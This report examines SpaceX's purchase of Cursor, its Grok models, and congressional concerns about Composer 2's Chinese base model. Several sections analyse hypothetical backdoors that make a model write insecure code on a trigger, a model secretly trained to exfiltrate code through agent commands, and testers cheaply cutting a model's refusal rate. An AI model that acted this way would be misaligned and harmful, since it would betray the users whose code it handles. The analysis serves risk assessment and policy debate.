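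On 16 June, three weeks before the first jointly trained model came out, SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy Cursor with its own shares, as Dina (2026) reported in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*. By IDC's count, SpaceX's shares had begun trading two trading days earlier. CBS News' *SpaceX to buy AI coding assistant Cursor for $60 billion* reports that SpaceX raised $75 billion in that offering, the largest in history. Paying for Cursor in shares let SpaceX keep that cash.

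The price was about twice Cursor's November valuation, and either 15 times annualized revenue based on Forbes's figure or 23 times based on IDC's. The deal took effect on 14 August and made Anysphere a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). In its statement that day, Cursor again emphasized hardware, saying it would have access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs and could build models that were stronger and "more economical to run" (quoted in Sunil, 2026, *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*).

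### Did the larger model come out?

In May, Cursor announced that it would train a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. That model probably came out as Grok 4.5 on 8 July, though neither company seems to have said so explicitly.

Several facts suggest that the larger model was Grok 4.5. It was the first model that Cursor and SpaceXAI trained together, and it came out seven or eight weeks after Cursor said the larger model was in training. Cursor called it its most intelligent model so far. SpaceXAI would also have had enough hardware. Moon reports that it trained Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. Ten times Composer 2.5's total training compute would be roughly 4 × 10²⁶ operations. SpaceXAI would have needed about 59,000 GPUs to do that in the 78 days between the partnership and the release, assuming each sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second. Fewer would have been enough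 if training had begun earlier.

There is also some evidence that Grok 4.5 is not the promised model. Cursor's announcement of it doesn't mention training from scratch or a tenfold increase in compute. In early December, Cursor's page for Composer still said that the larger model was in training. If that is accurate, the promised model hasn't come out yet. More likely, nobody updated the text, because the page still compares Composer 2.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which were several versions old by then.

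Grok 4.5 differed from Composer 2 in one important way, its use of Cursor's data. The July announcement says that training included trillions of tokens recording how real developers and agents worked together. Cursor had never been so specific about the source of Composer 2's data. SpaceX thus got training data that xAI could not have collected from a chatbot, and Cursor got a base model from inside its own company.

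The later joint models were competitive but not clearly the best. Grok 4.6 scored 69.9 percent on version 3.2 of CursorBench, just behind Claude Fable 5 at its maximum setting, which scored 70.5 percent, according to tbreak. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Grok 4.6 scored 65.9 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73 percent. SpaceXAI charged less than half as much per token for Grok 4.6 as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol, so low prices remained part of the strategy.

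### What "Cursor is now Grok Build" means

The banner "Cursor is now Grok Build" on Cursor's website refers to the product, not to a model. SpaceX's AI unit, by then called SpaceXSI, announced on 30 November that the Cursor desktop app would be renamed Grok Build. SpaceX already had a terminal coding agent called Grok Build, which now uses Cursor's harness and is a companion to the desktop app.

The name Grok Build is confusing partly because it was also the name of a model. Cursor's documentation listed Grok Build 0.1 until 8 July, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), which tracks changes to the site.

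Faisal reports that the Cursor logo stays and existing scripts keep working, but that from 7 December teams have to address the agent as @Build instead of @Cursor in programs such as Slack. SpaceXSI also says it rewrote the app and made it three to ten times faster. A new window for managing agents no longer depends on the internals of VS Code, the Microsoft editor Cursor started from.

### Is Composer still available?

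Customers can still use Composer 2.5, but not Composer 2. Cursor removed Composer 2 from its documentation in the same July update that added Grok 4.5. On 23 November, Cursor's *Models & Pricing* listed Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 in every paid plan. The Composer page was still online after the change of name.

Composer has become the budget option. Cursor calls it "our most price efficient coding model", and by early November the model menu on Cursor's home page listed only Grok. Standard Composer 2.5 is still much cheaper than Grok 4.7, but the Fast variant costs more per token than Grok 4.7 at normal speed. Cursor has also told Congress that it will explore phasing out Chinese models, which would presumably include Composer 2.5 because its base model is Chinese.

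The new plans also largely remove the reseller's problem. Customers on the $8 Plus plan can't use Claude or GPT. Customers on the $30 plan and above can, but they pay the supplier's list price from the first request. Teams and larger companies also pay Cursor an extra fee per token for some of these models. A heavy Claude user therefore no longer costs Cursor more than the subscription brings in, though that user has less reason to choose Cursor over Claude Code.

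This could hurt a product that many developers chose because it worked with every leading model. Futurum warned in April that business customers could no longer take that neutrality for granted. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, made a similar point and added that a rival's decision about access to its models could determine whether SpaceX's bet pays off.

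The rival is OpenAI, which said in August that it would cut off Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. Faisal writes that it did, but AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended the deadline and hasn't set a new one. AlternativeTo is probably right, because Cursor's price list from 23 November still shows OpenAI's models as supported. The terminal version of Grok Build also works with models from Anthropic and Google and with several open-weight models.

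## What security risks did US lawmakers see, and what is the evidence?

Members of Congress worried that Composer 2 could expose American code to China, contain hidden faults, or use technology taken from American companies. Most of their published evidence concerns other Chinese models or Moonshot's later work, and their letters cite no test of Composer 2 itself. Some Cursor customers' data leaked in autumn 2026, but Cursor traces that breach to a key exposed by Fireworks AI, its American supplier. Even so, Cursor told Congress it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models.

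### The House investigation

On 29 April 2026, six weeks after Composer 2 came out, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell. They also wrote to Airbnb, which used Alibaba's Qwen models for customer service and had publicly called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026).

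The chairmen were mainly concerned about how much Cursor can access. A coding agent may read a company's login system, its encryption, and its fixes for security holes that attackers don't know about yet. The chairmen also noted that Cursor's public materials didn't mention FedRAMP authorization, the US government's security approval for cloud services. That would be a reason to keep Cursor out of sensitive government work whatever model it ran.

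The lawmakers gave Cursor two weeks to produce documents on its dealings with Chinese companies, the models it had considered besides Kimi K2.5, and its internal discussions about disclosing the base model. They also wanted a description of every path that customers' code takes, and of any tests Cursor had run for backdoors in the Chinese models it used. If it had run none, it had to explain why.

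Some of the letter's evidence is weak. The chairmen wrote that Chinese models had grown from 1 percent of the world's AI workloads in late 2024 to 30 percent a year later, but their source is a post on the blogging site Medium. They also wrote that Composer 2 had reportedly beaten leading American models, although GPT-5.4 scored higher on all three benchmarks that Cursor published.

In late July the committees sent similar questions to the food delivery company DoorDash, but in a softer tone. In the letter, quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), they acknowledge that companies may choose Chinese models for their ability, low cost and flexibility, and call for "appropriately tailored safeguards" in sensitive uses.

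In a letter of 29 July to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, Senator Tom Cotton (2026), the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called Cursor's case "especially concerning" because large defense contractors use Cursor to write software for the Pentagon. The Pentagon already barred its contractors from using DeepSeek. Cotton proposed extending the ban to other Chinese models and to contractors across the government.

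### What the committees reported in November

The two committees published a 50-page report on 20 November, with a separate classified annex. They had reviewed documents and internal evaluations from Anysphere, Airbnb and DoorDash, and received classified briefings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which covers roughly the first 20 pages of the report, the committees didn't accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law in those pages, but presented them as examples of a wider problem.

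The committees reported Anysphere's phase-out plan and described how an outside developer had discovered Composer 2's base. Of the other two companies, Airbnb ran customized Qwen models on American servers, and one of these models handled about 80,000 customer conversations a day. DoorDash counted 25 Chinese model families that had each cost it at least $5,000 to run.

The report makes 12 recommendations. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main ones, including an American open-weight initiative, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a ban on using them for federal contract work or in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. According to Bot Mutiny, the ban would also cover the government's own systems and allow narrow waivers. The committees also want companies to record which models their products contain.

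A contractor ban would affect Cursor most directly. A defense contractor could presumably keep the editor but would have to turn off Composer 2.5, which has the same Chinese base model as Composer 2.

### Could customers' code reach China?

This risk is the easiest to assess because it depends mainly on who runs the servers. When someone uses a Chinese company's own app, the text they type goes to that company's servers, where the company can store it and Chinese authorities can demand it. The House select committee made this complaint about DeepSeek's website and app in an earlier report, calling them "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", according to CyberScoop.

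Downloaded weights are a file of numbers, which can't open a network connection or send prompts to Moonshot. A request to Composer 2 went from the customer's editor to Cursor's systems and then to a server running the model, and the reply came back the same way. Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks, so neither the request nor the reply passed through Moonshot.

Who controls the servers matters more than where they are, because a company under Chinese jurisdiction could send data to Beijing from a server in Virginia. The chairmen recognized this and asked Cursor for the corporate parent of every company that handled its customers' data, as well as where each company stored the data.

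Hosting the model in the US or Europe prevents code from reaching China in the ordinary way, but the model could still have hidden behavior. A coding agent can run commands through its harness, and a command can upload a file. A model secretly trained to do so could therefore try to send code to an outside address, even from an American server. Cursor or its customer could stop this by limiting the addresses the agent can reach or by requiring a person to approve commands. The attempt would also leave a record in the logs.

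### Censorship and insecure code

In their April letter, the chairmen wrote that leading Chinese models had repeated Communist Party positions far more often than comparable American ones in federal tests. Their source is a September 2025 evaluation by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which covered DeepSeek's models and came out four months before Kimi K2.5. Moonshot may well have trained Kimi to do the same, since it works under the same Chinese rules, but a test of DeepSeek's models can't establish that.

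Political bias would also do limited damage in a coding tool, because most programming doesn't involve political subjects. It might appear if a developer asked for a menu of countries and the model listed Taiwan as a province of China, or if the model wrote a forum filter that blocked criticism of Beijing.

Lawmakers have made two versions of a more serious charge, that Chinese models write insecure code. The House committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned a politically sensitive topic. Cotton wrote that Chinese models produce "more vulnerable code when the user is American", citing a study by the consulting firm Booz Allen, but he doesn't name the models. His version is much more alarming because it would affect nearly all of Cursor's American customers, whereas few prompts for ordinary business software mention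 topics such as Tibet. But a model usually isn't told a user's nationality and would have to guess it from clues such as a company's name.

Neither version requires deliberate sabotage, because training a model to avoid certain subjects could change how it behaves when they come up, including in code. A saboteur would probably choose a trigger more likely than those subjects to appear in valuable software.

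It's also hard to predict whether Composer 2 would have inherited such a fault from Kimi K2.5. Cursor's further training could have weakened it, but sensitive topics probably appeared rarely in the training tasks, which would have left little chance to correct the fault.

Testing would be cheap. A researcher could give the model the same programming request many times, with a sensitive detail in half of the prompts, and count how many programs contain a security hole. Suppose the true rates are 20 percent without the detail and 25 percent with it. With n programs in each group, the standard error of the difference is

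√(0.20 × 0.80/n + 0.25 × 0.75/n).

With 100 programs in each group, this is about 6 percentage points, so chance could easily hide the effect. With 1,000 in each group, it is 1.9 points, and a 5-point difference would stand out. If each of the 2,000 requests used 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, the whole test would cost $20 at standard Composer 2 prices, not including the work of checking the code. Anyone with a Cursor subscription could still run it on Composer 2.5.

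### Could a backdoor survive Cursor's training?

A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when a model sees a particular trigger. For example, a model might normally write sound code but leave a security hole when a user's files mention a certain defense contractor. Cotton wrote that backdoors "may be embedded" in Chinese open-weight models and that audits give limited assurance. In the April letter, the chairmen asked Cursor how it checks for backdoors but didn't allege that Kimi K2.5 has one.

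Cotton is right about audits. Nobody can yet work out everything the model will do by reading its trillion parameters, so testers mostly have to try prompts and watch the results. Suppose one prompt in a million contains the trigger. A tester who tries 10,000 prompts has about a 1 percent chance of finding it. Cursor had more than a million daily users, and if each sent ten prompts a day, the trigger would come up about ten times a day.

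Further training has the same limitation. Researchers have deliberately planted triggers in models and then trained the models further in ordinary ways. The hidden behavior survived in some of these experiments and faded in others. It can survive because training directly corrects only what a model does on the training examples, and the trigger may never appear in them.

Cursor estimates that its training used about three times as much computation as the base model's, which is unusually heavy. This changed the weights substantially and could have damaged a backdoor by accident. But reinforcement learning rewarded Composer for code that worked and was well written. A login function with a subtle security hole can pass every test that checks whether it lets the right people in, so a reward based on those tests wouldn't have discouraged the hole.

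There are also reasons to doubt that Moonshot would plant a backdoor. It can't withdraw the weights it published, so researchers can keep testing them for years, with better methods than exist today. One confirmed trigger would probably end Moonshot's business abroad. Moonshot also couldn't know in January 2026 who would build on the model or how much they would change it. A backdoor is therefore less likely, but an intelligence agency might accept these risks for a valuable enough target.

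The usual protections, such as human review, automatic security checks, and limits on the agent's access, help against both careless and malicious code. In April, Cursor announced a partnership with the security company Chainguard to steer its agents toward vetted software packages. The chairmen took this as a sign that Cursor saw a risk in how agents choose packages, but American models pose that risk too. These precautions are probably enough for most companies. A contractor writing weapons software has much more to lose from a rare trigger, so it has a much stronger reason to avoid a risk it can't trace.

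### The distillation accusations

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. It is often legitimate, and AI companies regularly use it to make smaller versions of their own models. American companies object when a competitor violates their terms of service by distilling their models.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of doing this on a large scale. The April letter cites more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to DW, Anthropic linked over 3.4 million of them, or about a fifth, to Moonshot, and said the targets included Claude's reasoning, coding, tool use and computer vision.

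That would be a small amount of text for pretraining. If each exchange ran to 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 7 billion tokens, less than 0.05 percent of the 15 trillion Moonshot used to turn Kimi K2 into K2.5. But it would be a lot for fine-tuning, which uses much less data, so distilled text could affect the model far more than its small volume would suggest.

Anthropic's February accusation could apply to Kimi K2.5, which came out about four weeks earlier and whose main selling points included tool use and vision. But the chairmen's letter doesn't connect the exchanges with any particular Kimi model. It says only that Moonshot was one of the accused companies and that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's model.

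The second accusation came from the White House and concerned a later model, Kimi K3. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop K3. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying* (2026) quotes him as saying that Moonshot had built a platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also accused the company of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026) points out that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 contained Fable's outputs.

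Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, answered with a joke, reported in Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Xia said that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have set a Guinness world record by researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in about 15 days. These dates make it very unlikely that Fable shaped most of K3's training. They don't rule out a short final round of fine-tuning on Fable's answers, or show whether Moonshot had distilled earlier Claude models.

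*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers also objected to the lack of evidence. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). According to DW, the ministry accused American companies of distilling Chinese models and called Washington's position a double standard.

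Bot Mutiny reports that in September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that accused six leading Chinese developers of running industrial-scale distillation campaigns, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

The July accusation can't apply to Composer 2, because Moonshot released K3 four months after Composer 2 came out. But if Moonshot trained K2.5 on Claude's answers, Composer 2 inherited some of what K2.5 learned from them. Cursor would then have been competing with Anthropic partly through abilities taken from Claude, while also buying Claude from Anthropic for its customers. Moonshot, not Cursor, would have broken Anthropic's terms, and no public evidence shows that Cursor knew of any distillation when it chose K2.5.

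The practical danger for Cursor was that sanctions could prohibit a commercial partnership like the one it used for Kimi K2.5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese developers if it found proof of copying.

The chairmen also argue that copying a model's abilities does not copy its safeguards. For a coding agent, the relevant safeguards are mostly refusals to help with hacking. A direct test could also settle whether Composer 2's safeguards were weaker than Claude's.

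### Hacking tools and dependence

The committees' strongest recent evidence concerns the hacking ability of a model from a different company, Zhipu, also called Z.ai. In September 2026 an American AI developer found that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. NIST called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. Its safeguards gave little protection. Bot Mutiny reports that testers spent an estimated $4,400 to cut the share of harmful requests the model refused from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

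The House Homeland Security Committee also points to South Korea, where an attacker broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in September and October, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Cursor's choice of base hardly affects these serious dangers, because an attacker can download an open model whether or not an American company has built a product on it.

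GLM-5, one of the three candidates Cursor tested, would have been a more awkward choice than Kimi K2.5. Its developer, Zhipu, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the companies on it.

The committees' other main argument is that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models and find them hard to remove. They compare this with Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap equipment spread through small American phone networks despite official warnings. Congress later had to provide $5 billion to replace it.

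The comparison suits some uses of AI better than others. Replacing a radio means sending someone up a tower, while Cursor can switch the model on its servers for all its customers at once. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one built into a larger system might take up to six months. Cursor's main cost would be retraining. It could apply some of what it learned from Composer to a new base, but it would have to repeat the continued pretraining and the RL.

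The chairmen have a good answer to this, which is that a company can easily remove a Chinese model only if it knows it has one. A phone company knows who made its radios, but a company can put a model in a product without knowing where it came from, because someone else may have copied, retrained and renamed it.

### The breach that began at Fireworks

In autumn 2026 an attacker did obtain data from some Cursor customers. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, gives the following sequence:

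1. Cursor had issued Fireworks an access key to a storage folder, which the two companies used to share data. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy data from the folder.
2. The folder held records of customers' agent sessions, mostly from 2025. A small number contained passwords or access keys that Cursor had failed to remove.
3. With those, the attacker got into several online tools that Cursor used, and reached archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials.
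4. On 29 October the attacker used one of the stolen credentials to place a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it.

Cursor says the session records came from fewer than 0.05 percent of its users. Customers who had turned on Privacy Mode, which keeps their sessions out of training, did not have their prompts or code exposed. Cursor last saw activity from the attacker on 1 November and blocked it.

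This account comes from Cursor, which has an interest in saying the problem started with someone else. But Cursor also accepts part of the blame for storing the data, issuing the key and leaving credentials in the records. It apologized to those affected, moved all its inference away from Fireworks, and cut off Fireworks' access to its data.

None of these steps depended on where the model came from. Most of the stolen records were older than Kimi K2.5, and Cursor would have had the same reason to share them if it had trained an American model with Fireworks' help. The leak resulted from the decision to train on customers' sessions, which meant collecting them and giving a supplier access. Cursor says it had permission to use these sessions for training, a clearer statement than any it had made about customer data in connection with Composer 2.

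The attack also followed a more ordinary pattern than the one lawmakers feared. Someone lost a key that opened a folder containing more keys. One breach can't show that American suppliers are riskier than Chinese models, because a well-made backdoor might go unnoticed. It does show that customers should ask about more than a model's country of origin. In their April letter, the chairmen asked Cursor which suppliers could retain customers' code and under what agreements, which is the more useful question here.

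### Arguments against restrictions

The first objection to a ban on Chinese bases is cost, since a typical long session cost about seven times as much on Claude Opus 4.6 as on standard Composer 2. Customers wouldn't necessarily pay the whole difference, because Cursor could train a cheap model from a Western base, though in March it had few good ones to choose from. But Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told The Record that companies driven by costs "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues".

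Restrictions could also reduce competition. Companies that can't build on open models have to buy from a few closed suppliers, some of which compete with their own customers, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with Cursor. Willison discusses an open letter that contains this argument, apparently written to discourage the government from limiting open-weight models. According to the letter, closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't detect, while many researchers can check open ones for faults.

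That security argument applies to Kimi K2.5, which researchers can download and test, but not to Composer 2. Cursor never released Composer 2's weights, so its customers had to trust Cursor's own checks.

The third objection, free speech, mainly concerns publishing and downloading models. In Junger v. Daley (2000), a US appeals court held that the Constitution's protection of speech covers computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Someone who publishes or studies model weights could make a similar argument, but it would be harder to win because people can't read a trillion numbers the way they read source code. The objection is much weaker against a rule on federal contracts, because the government has wide freedom to decide what it buys.

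US policymakers have mostly looked for a middle course. In July, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of theft and defended open-weight models in the same week. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that this distinction could allow action against particular Chinese companies without broad limits on open models. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

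A ban for defense work is easier to justify than a general one. Nobody can rule out a backdoor, and the government can afford to pay more for a model whose developer it can hold accountable. The public evidence doesn't show a danger large enough to justify a ban for ordinary businesses that run the weights on American servers and review their code.

### The plan to phase out Chinese models

Anysphere told the committees that it "plans to explore phasing out PRC-developed open-weight models ..." (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China). Constantin (2026) stresses in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* that the plan is exploratory, with no decision or timetable. Neither Cursor nor SpaceX answered CNBC, which first reported the story from an advance copy of the committees' report. Cursor's price list still included Composer 2.5 three days after the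 report was published.

The stated reason is geopolitical risk, which could mean sanctions, new laws or lost government customers. It isn't an admission that Cursor had found a fault in Kimi K2.5. SpaceX, which now owns Cursor, does a lot of work for the US government, so a ban on Chinese models in federal contracts would be a bigger problem for it than for an independent code editor company.

The plan is also much easier for Cursor to carry out than it would have been in March, because the Grok models it now promotes don't need a Chinese base model. Cursor might well have dropped Kimi K2.5 for commercial reasons even if Congress had never written to the company.

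## What must a company disclose about the model beneath its product?

In March 2026, no US statute required Cursor to tell customers that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, although the model's license may have required it. EU law probably required it too, because Cursor had retrained the model so heavily that it took on a model developer's duties. California requires companies to describe their training data but not to name a base model. Two proposals made public in November 2026 would go further, one of which covers only Chinese models.

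### Reasons to name the base

The simplest reason to disclose a base model is to credit its developer. Moonshot gave away Kimi K2.5's weights, so its return depends partly on reputation, and Cursor could have named the model in one sentence. The omission probably hurt Cursor more than Moonshot, which got far more publicity from the discovery than a line in a launch post would have brought.

Customers have a stronger claim to disclosure. The Pentagon already barred its contractors from using DeepSeek, and a cautious contractor might have extended that rule to every Chinese model. The contractor's developers could then have broken company policy by using Composer 2 with no way of knowing it. Composer 2's base became known after about a day, but Cursor has still not named the base of Composer 1 and 1.5.

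Knowing the base also helps people find inherited flaws. A developer who knows that a project uses version 0.20.2 of esbuild can look up that version's bugs, including the one that caused the false error reports in Cursor's example task. Researchers who know that Composer 2 is built on Kimi K2.5 can likewise test that public model for flaws. These tests are only a guide, because Cursor's training may have removed some of Kimi K2.5's flaws or added new ones.

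The last reason for disclosure is honesty about who did the work. On launch day, Aman Sanger claimed that every FLOP was dedicated to software engineering. That was true only of Cursor's own part, since by Lee Robinson's figure about a quarter of the computation had gone into Moonshot's general-purpose model. Leaving Kimi K2.5 out of the launch chart also hid a result in Cursor's favor, a gain of 25 points over that model on CursorBench.

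### Reasons to keep quiet

Cursor has never explained why it left Kimi out, so nobody outside the company knows which of the usual reasons applied.

One argument for withholding a base model's name is trade secrecy, since competitors who know the name know where to start if they want to copy the product. This is a poor defense of Composer 2, because Cursor published the name about a week after launch in a technical report that also described much of its training method. Cursor has kept its data sources and most of its reward signal secret, and naming Kimi at launch would have revealed neither.

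Robinson came closest to arguing that the model had changed too much for its origin to matter. This argument fits Composer 2 better than most products, since Cursor says it did three-quarters of the training. But heavy retraining is a better reason to rename a model than to leave its origin undisclosed. Much of the model's knowledge still came from Moonshot, and a buyer worried about a hidden trigger would want to know the origin no matter how much training followed.

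Political stigma is the most believable motive, and the risk was real. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that parts of the administration had already tried to impose de facto bans on foreign open models. According to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow motion ban on Chinese AI models*, a source close to the government described a slower approach that included public pressure campaigns against American companies using these models. Openness did not protect Airbnb, which had publicly praised Qwen and still received a letter from the House chairmen.

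Stigma is a weaker justification for not disclosing a base model. If some customers would leave after learning where a model came from, the information matters to them, even if their fears are exaggerated. The commercial damage may also be smaller than companies expect. Cursor's revenue kept growing after March, although it might have grown faster without the controversy.

### The EU's one-third rule

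The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks. The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest that it normally does if its own training used more than a third as much computation as the original model's training.

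It would be easy to misapply this to Composer 2, because a quarter is less than a third. But Robinson's quarter is Kimi's share of the total, while the test compares Cursor's training with Kimi's. If the base's share of the total is s, the ratio is

(1 − s)/s.

| Case | Base's share of total | Cursor's training relative to the base's |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2, Robinson's figure | 25% | 3 times |
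| Composer 2, without generating rollouts | up to 31% | at least 2.2 times |
| Composer 2.5, Cursor's figure | 15% | 5.7 times |
| The Commission's threshold | 75% | one-third |

The second row matters because, for a base like Kimi K2.5, the test counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the weights, which probably excludes generating rollouts. Cursor's 4-bit arithmetic doesn't lower its total, because the Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of precision.

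The result would hold even if Robinson exaggerated a lot. If Kimi K2.5 took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴. About 660 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would reach that in five weeks. Cursor very likely used more than that to train a trillion-parameter model.

Cursor could object that Composer 2 is too narrow to be a general-purpose model, and Sanger's remark that it wouldn't help with taxes would support this. But the Commission's examples of models that are too narrow include ones that only transcribe speech or play chess. Programming covers a much wider range of tasks than chess, and the Commission treats code as a form of text. Selling Composer 2 only inside Cursor's products doesn't prevent it from being on the market, because a model also counts as being on the market when its provider builds it into a product available in the EU.

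Cursor was therefore probably the provider of Composer 2. This is an inference from published figures, not a finding by the European Commission. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's *General FAQ* still included the one-third rule in April 2026, and described it as exceptional for a modifier to become a provider.

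### What a provider has to reveal

A company that modifies a general-purpose model has duties only for its modification. It must adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the content it used for training, and document its changes for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The Commission's standard form for the summary has a line for the name of any general-purpose model that the provider modified, so a customer could learn about the base from a public document. Cursor's technical report names Kimi K2.5 but not the sources of Cursor's training data, so the report alone wouldn't meet these requirements.

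Some open-source models are exempt from part of these duties, but the exemption requires public weights, which Composer 2 doesn't have.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until a year later. By then Cursor had removed Composer 2 from its documentation. Composer 2.5 was still on sale, so any fine would more likely concern that model. Cursor had named the model's base but had not described the additional pretraining data.

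### The presumption of systemic risk

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. For a modified model, the Commission counts the computation used for both the base model and the modification. It also counts the computation used to generate private synthetic data, including data the developer later discards, so Cursor's rollouts would probably count.

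By a rough estimate, training took 6 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5 and 2.4 × 10²⁵ for the finished Composer 2. That would put the base below the threshold and Composer 2 well above it. Composer 2 would exceed the threshold even if its total were half as large. Composer 2.5, at about 4 × 10²⁵, would exceed it by more.

A provider in this position has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. It can contest the classification, and Cursor could point out that stronger models were already on the market. These duties would do more for safety than naming the base, but they depend on the same unpublished figures. Robinson offered his compute estimate to show how much of Composer 2 was Cursor's own work, but claiming more of the work makes it harder for Cursor to avoid a provider's duties.

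### What US law requires

The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers, including by leaving out a fact that would affect their decision. Cursor never said it had trained Composer 2 from scratch. A case would depend on whether phrases such as "our first continued pretraining run" gave customers that impression, and whether knowing the model's origin would have changed what they bought.

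*California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (State of California, 2024), in force since 1 January 2026, is more specific. It applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system for the public or substantially modifies one. A substantial modification is a new version that materially changes how the system works or performs, and the definition expressly includes the results of fine-tuning. Composer 2 almost certainly qualifies, so Cursor had to post information about the model's training data on its website before releasing the model to Californians.

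The law lists 12 items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data. It doesn't list the name of the base model. The law covers data "used by the developer", which most naturally means Cursor's own data and not the roughly 31 trillion tokens that Moonshot used, so Cursor could have complied fully without mentioning Kimi.

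AB 2013 would be more useful on the questions that Cursor's technical report did not answer. Customers would learn where the code used for training came from and whether it included personal information. This matters because Cursor has since said that it had permission to train on customers' sessions.

A vague answer might be enough in practice. California's law requires a "high-level summary", but Conventus Law points out that it doesn't define the term or provide a way to ensure compliance. Alston & Bird's *California Passes Generative AI Training Transparency Bill* adds that the law sets no fines and leaves existing trade-secret protections in place. Even so, xAI, now part of Cursor's owner SpaceX, sued California over the law in December 2025, arguing that it would force the company to give up trade secrets.

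### A bill of materials for AI

In their November 2026 report, the two House committees recommended an AI bill of materials and a model provenance standard, a common way of recording where a model came from. The bill of materials is borrowed from software security, where it lists a program's components and their versions. When someone finds a fault in a component, companies can search these lists for affected products.

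An entry for Composer 2 might list Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot AI as the base, Anysphere's continued pretraining and RL as the changes, and Fireworks AI as the host. That would have answered several of the questions the chairmen sent to Cursor in April. The committees also want to ban Chinese models in federal contract work, and that ban would depend on records like these.

The difficult part is deciding how far back the list should go. It is easy to record that Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 from Kimi K2, but distillation is harder to record. If Moonshot trained on Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, a complete list might have to include Claude, and Moonshot would have little reason to admit doing so. To check the list, customers would need an auditor with access to the model, or clues such as the matching tokenizer.

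### A disclosure rule for Chinese models

Officials at the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed a narrower rule that would make American companies say on their websites if they use Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story. Reuters' three sources described the rule as a way to discourage such use without restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would be formally proposed or adopted.

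John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, welcomed the idea as "an important step". He added that Chinese models remain risky even when American companies run them on their own systems.

A rule like this would have helped customers who wanted to avoid Composer 2 because of its origin. But the rule is meant at least partly to "name and shame" companies, as Reuters put it, which makes it less informative than a bill of materials. Customers would learn nothing from it about a product with an undisclosed American base. A bare notice also wouldn't distinguish a company that sends data to a Chinese service from one that runs downloaded weights on American servers.

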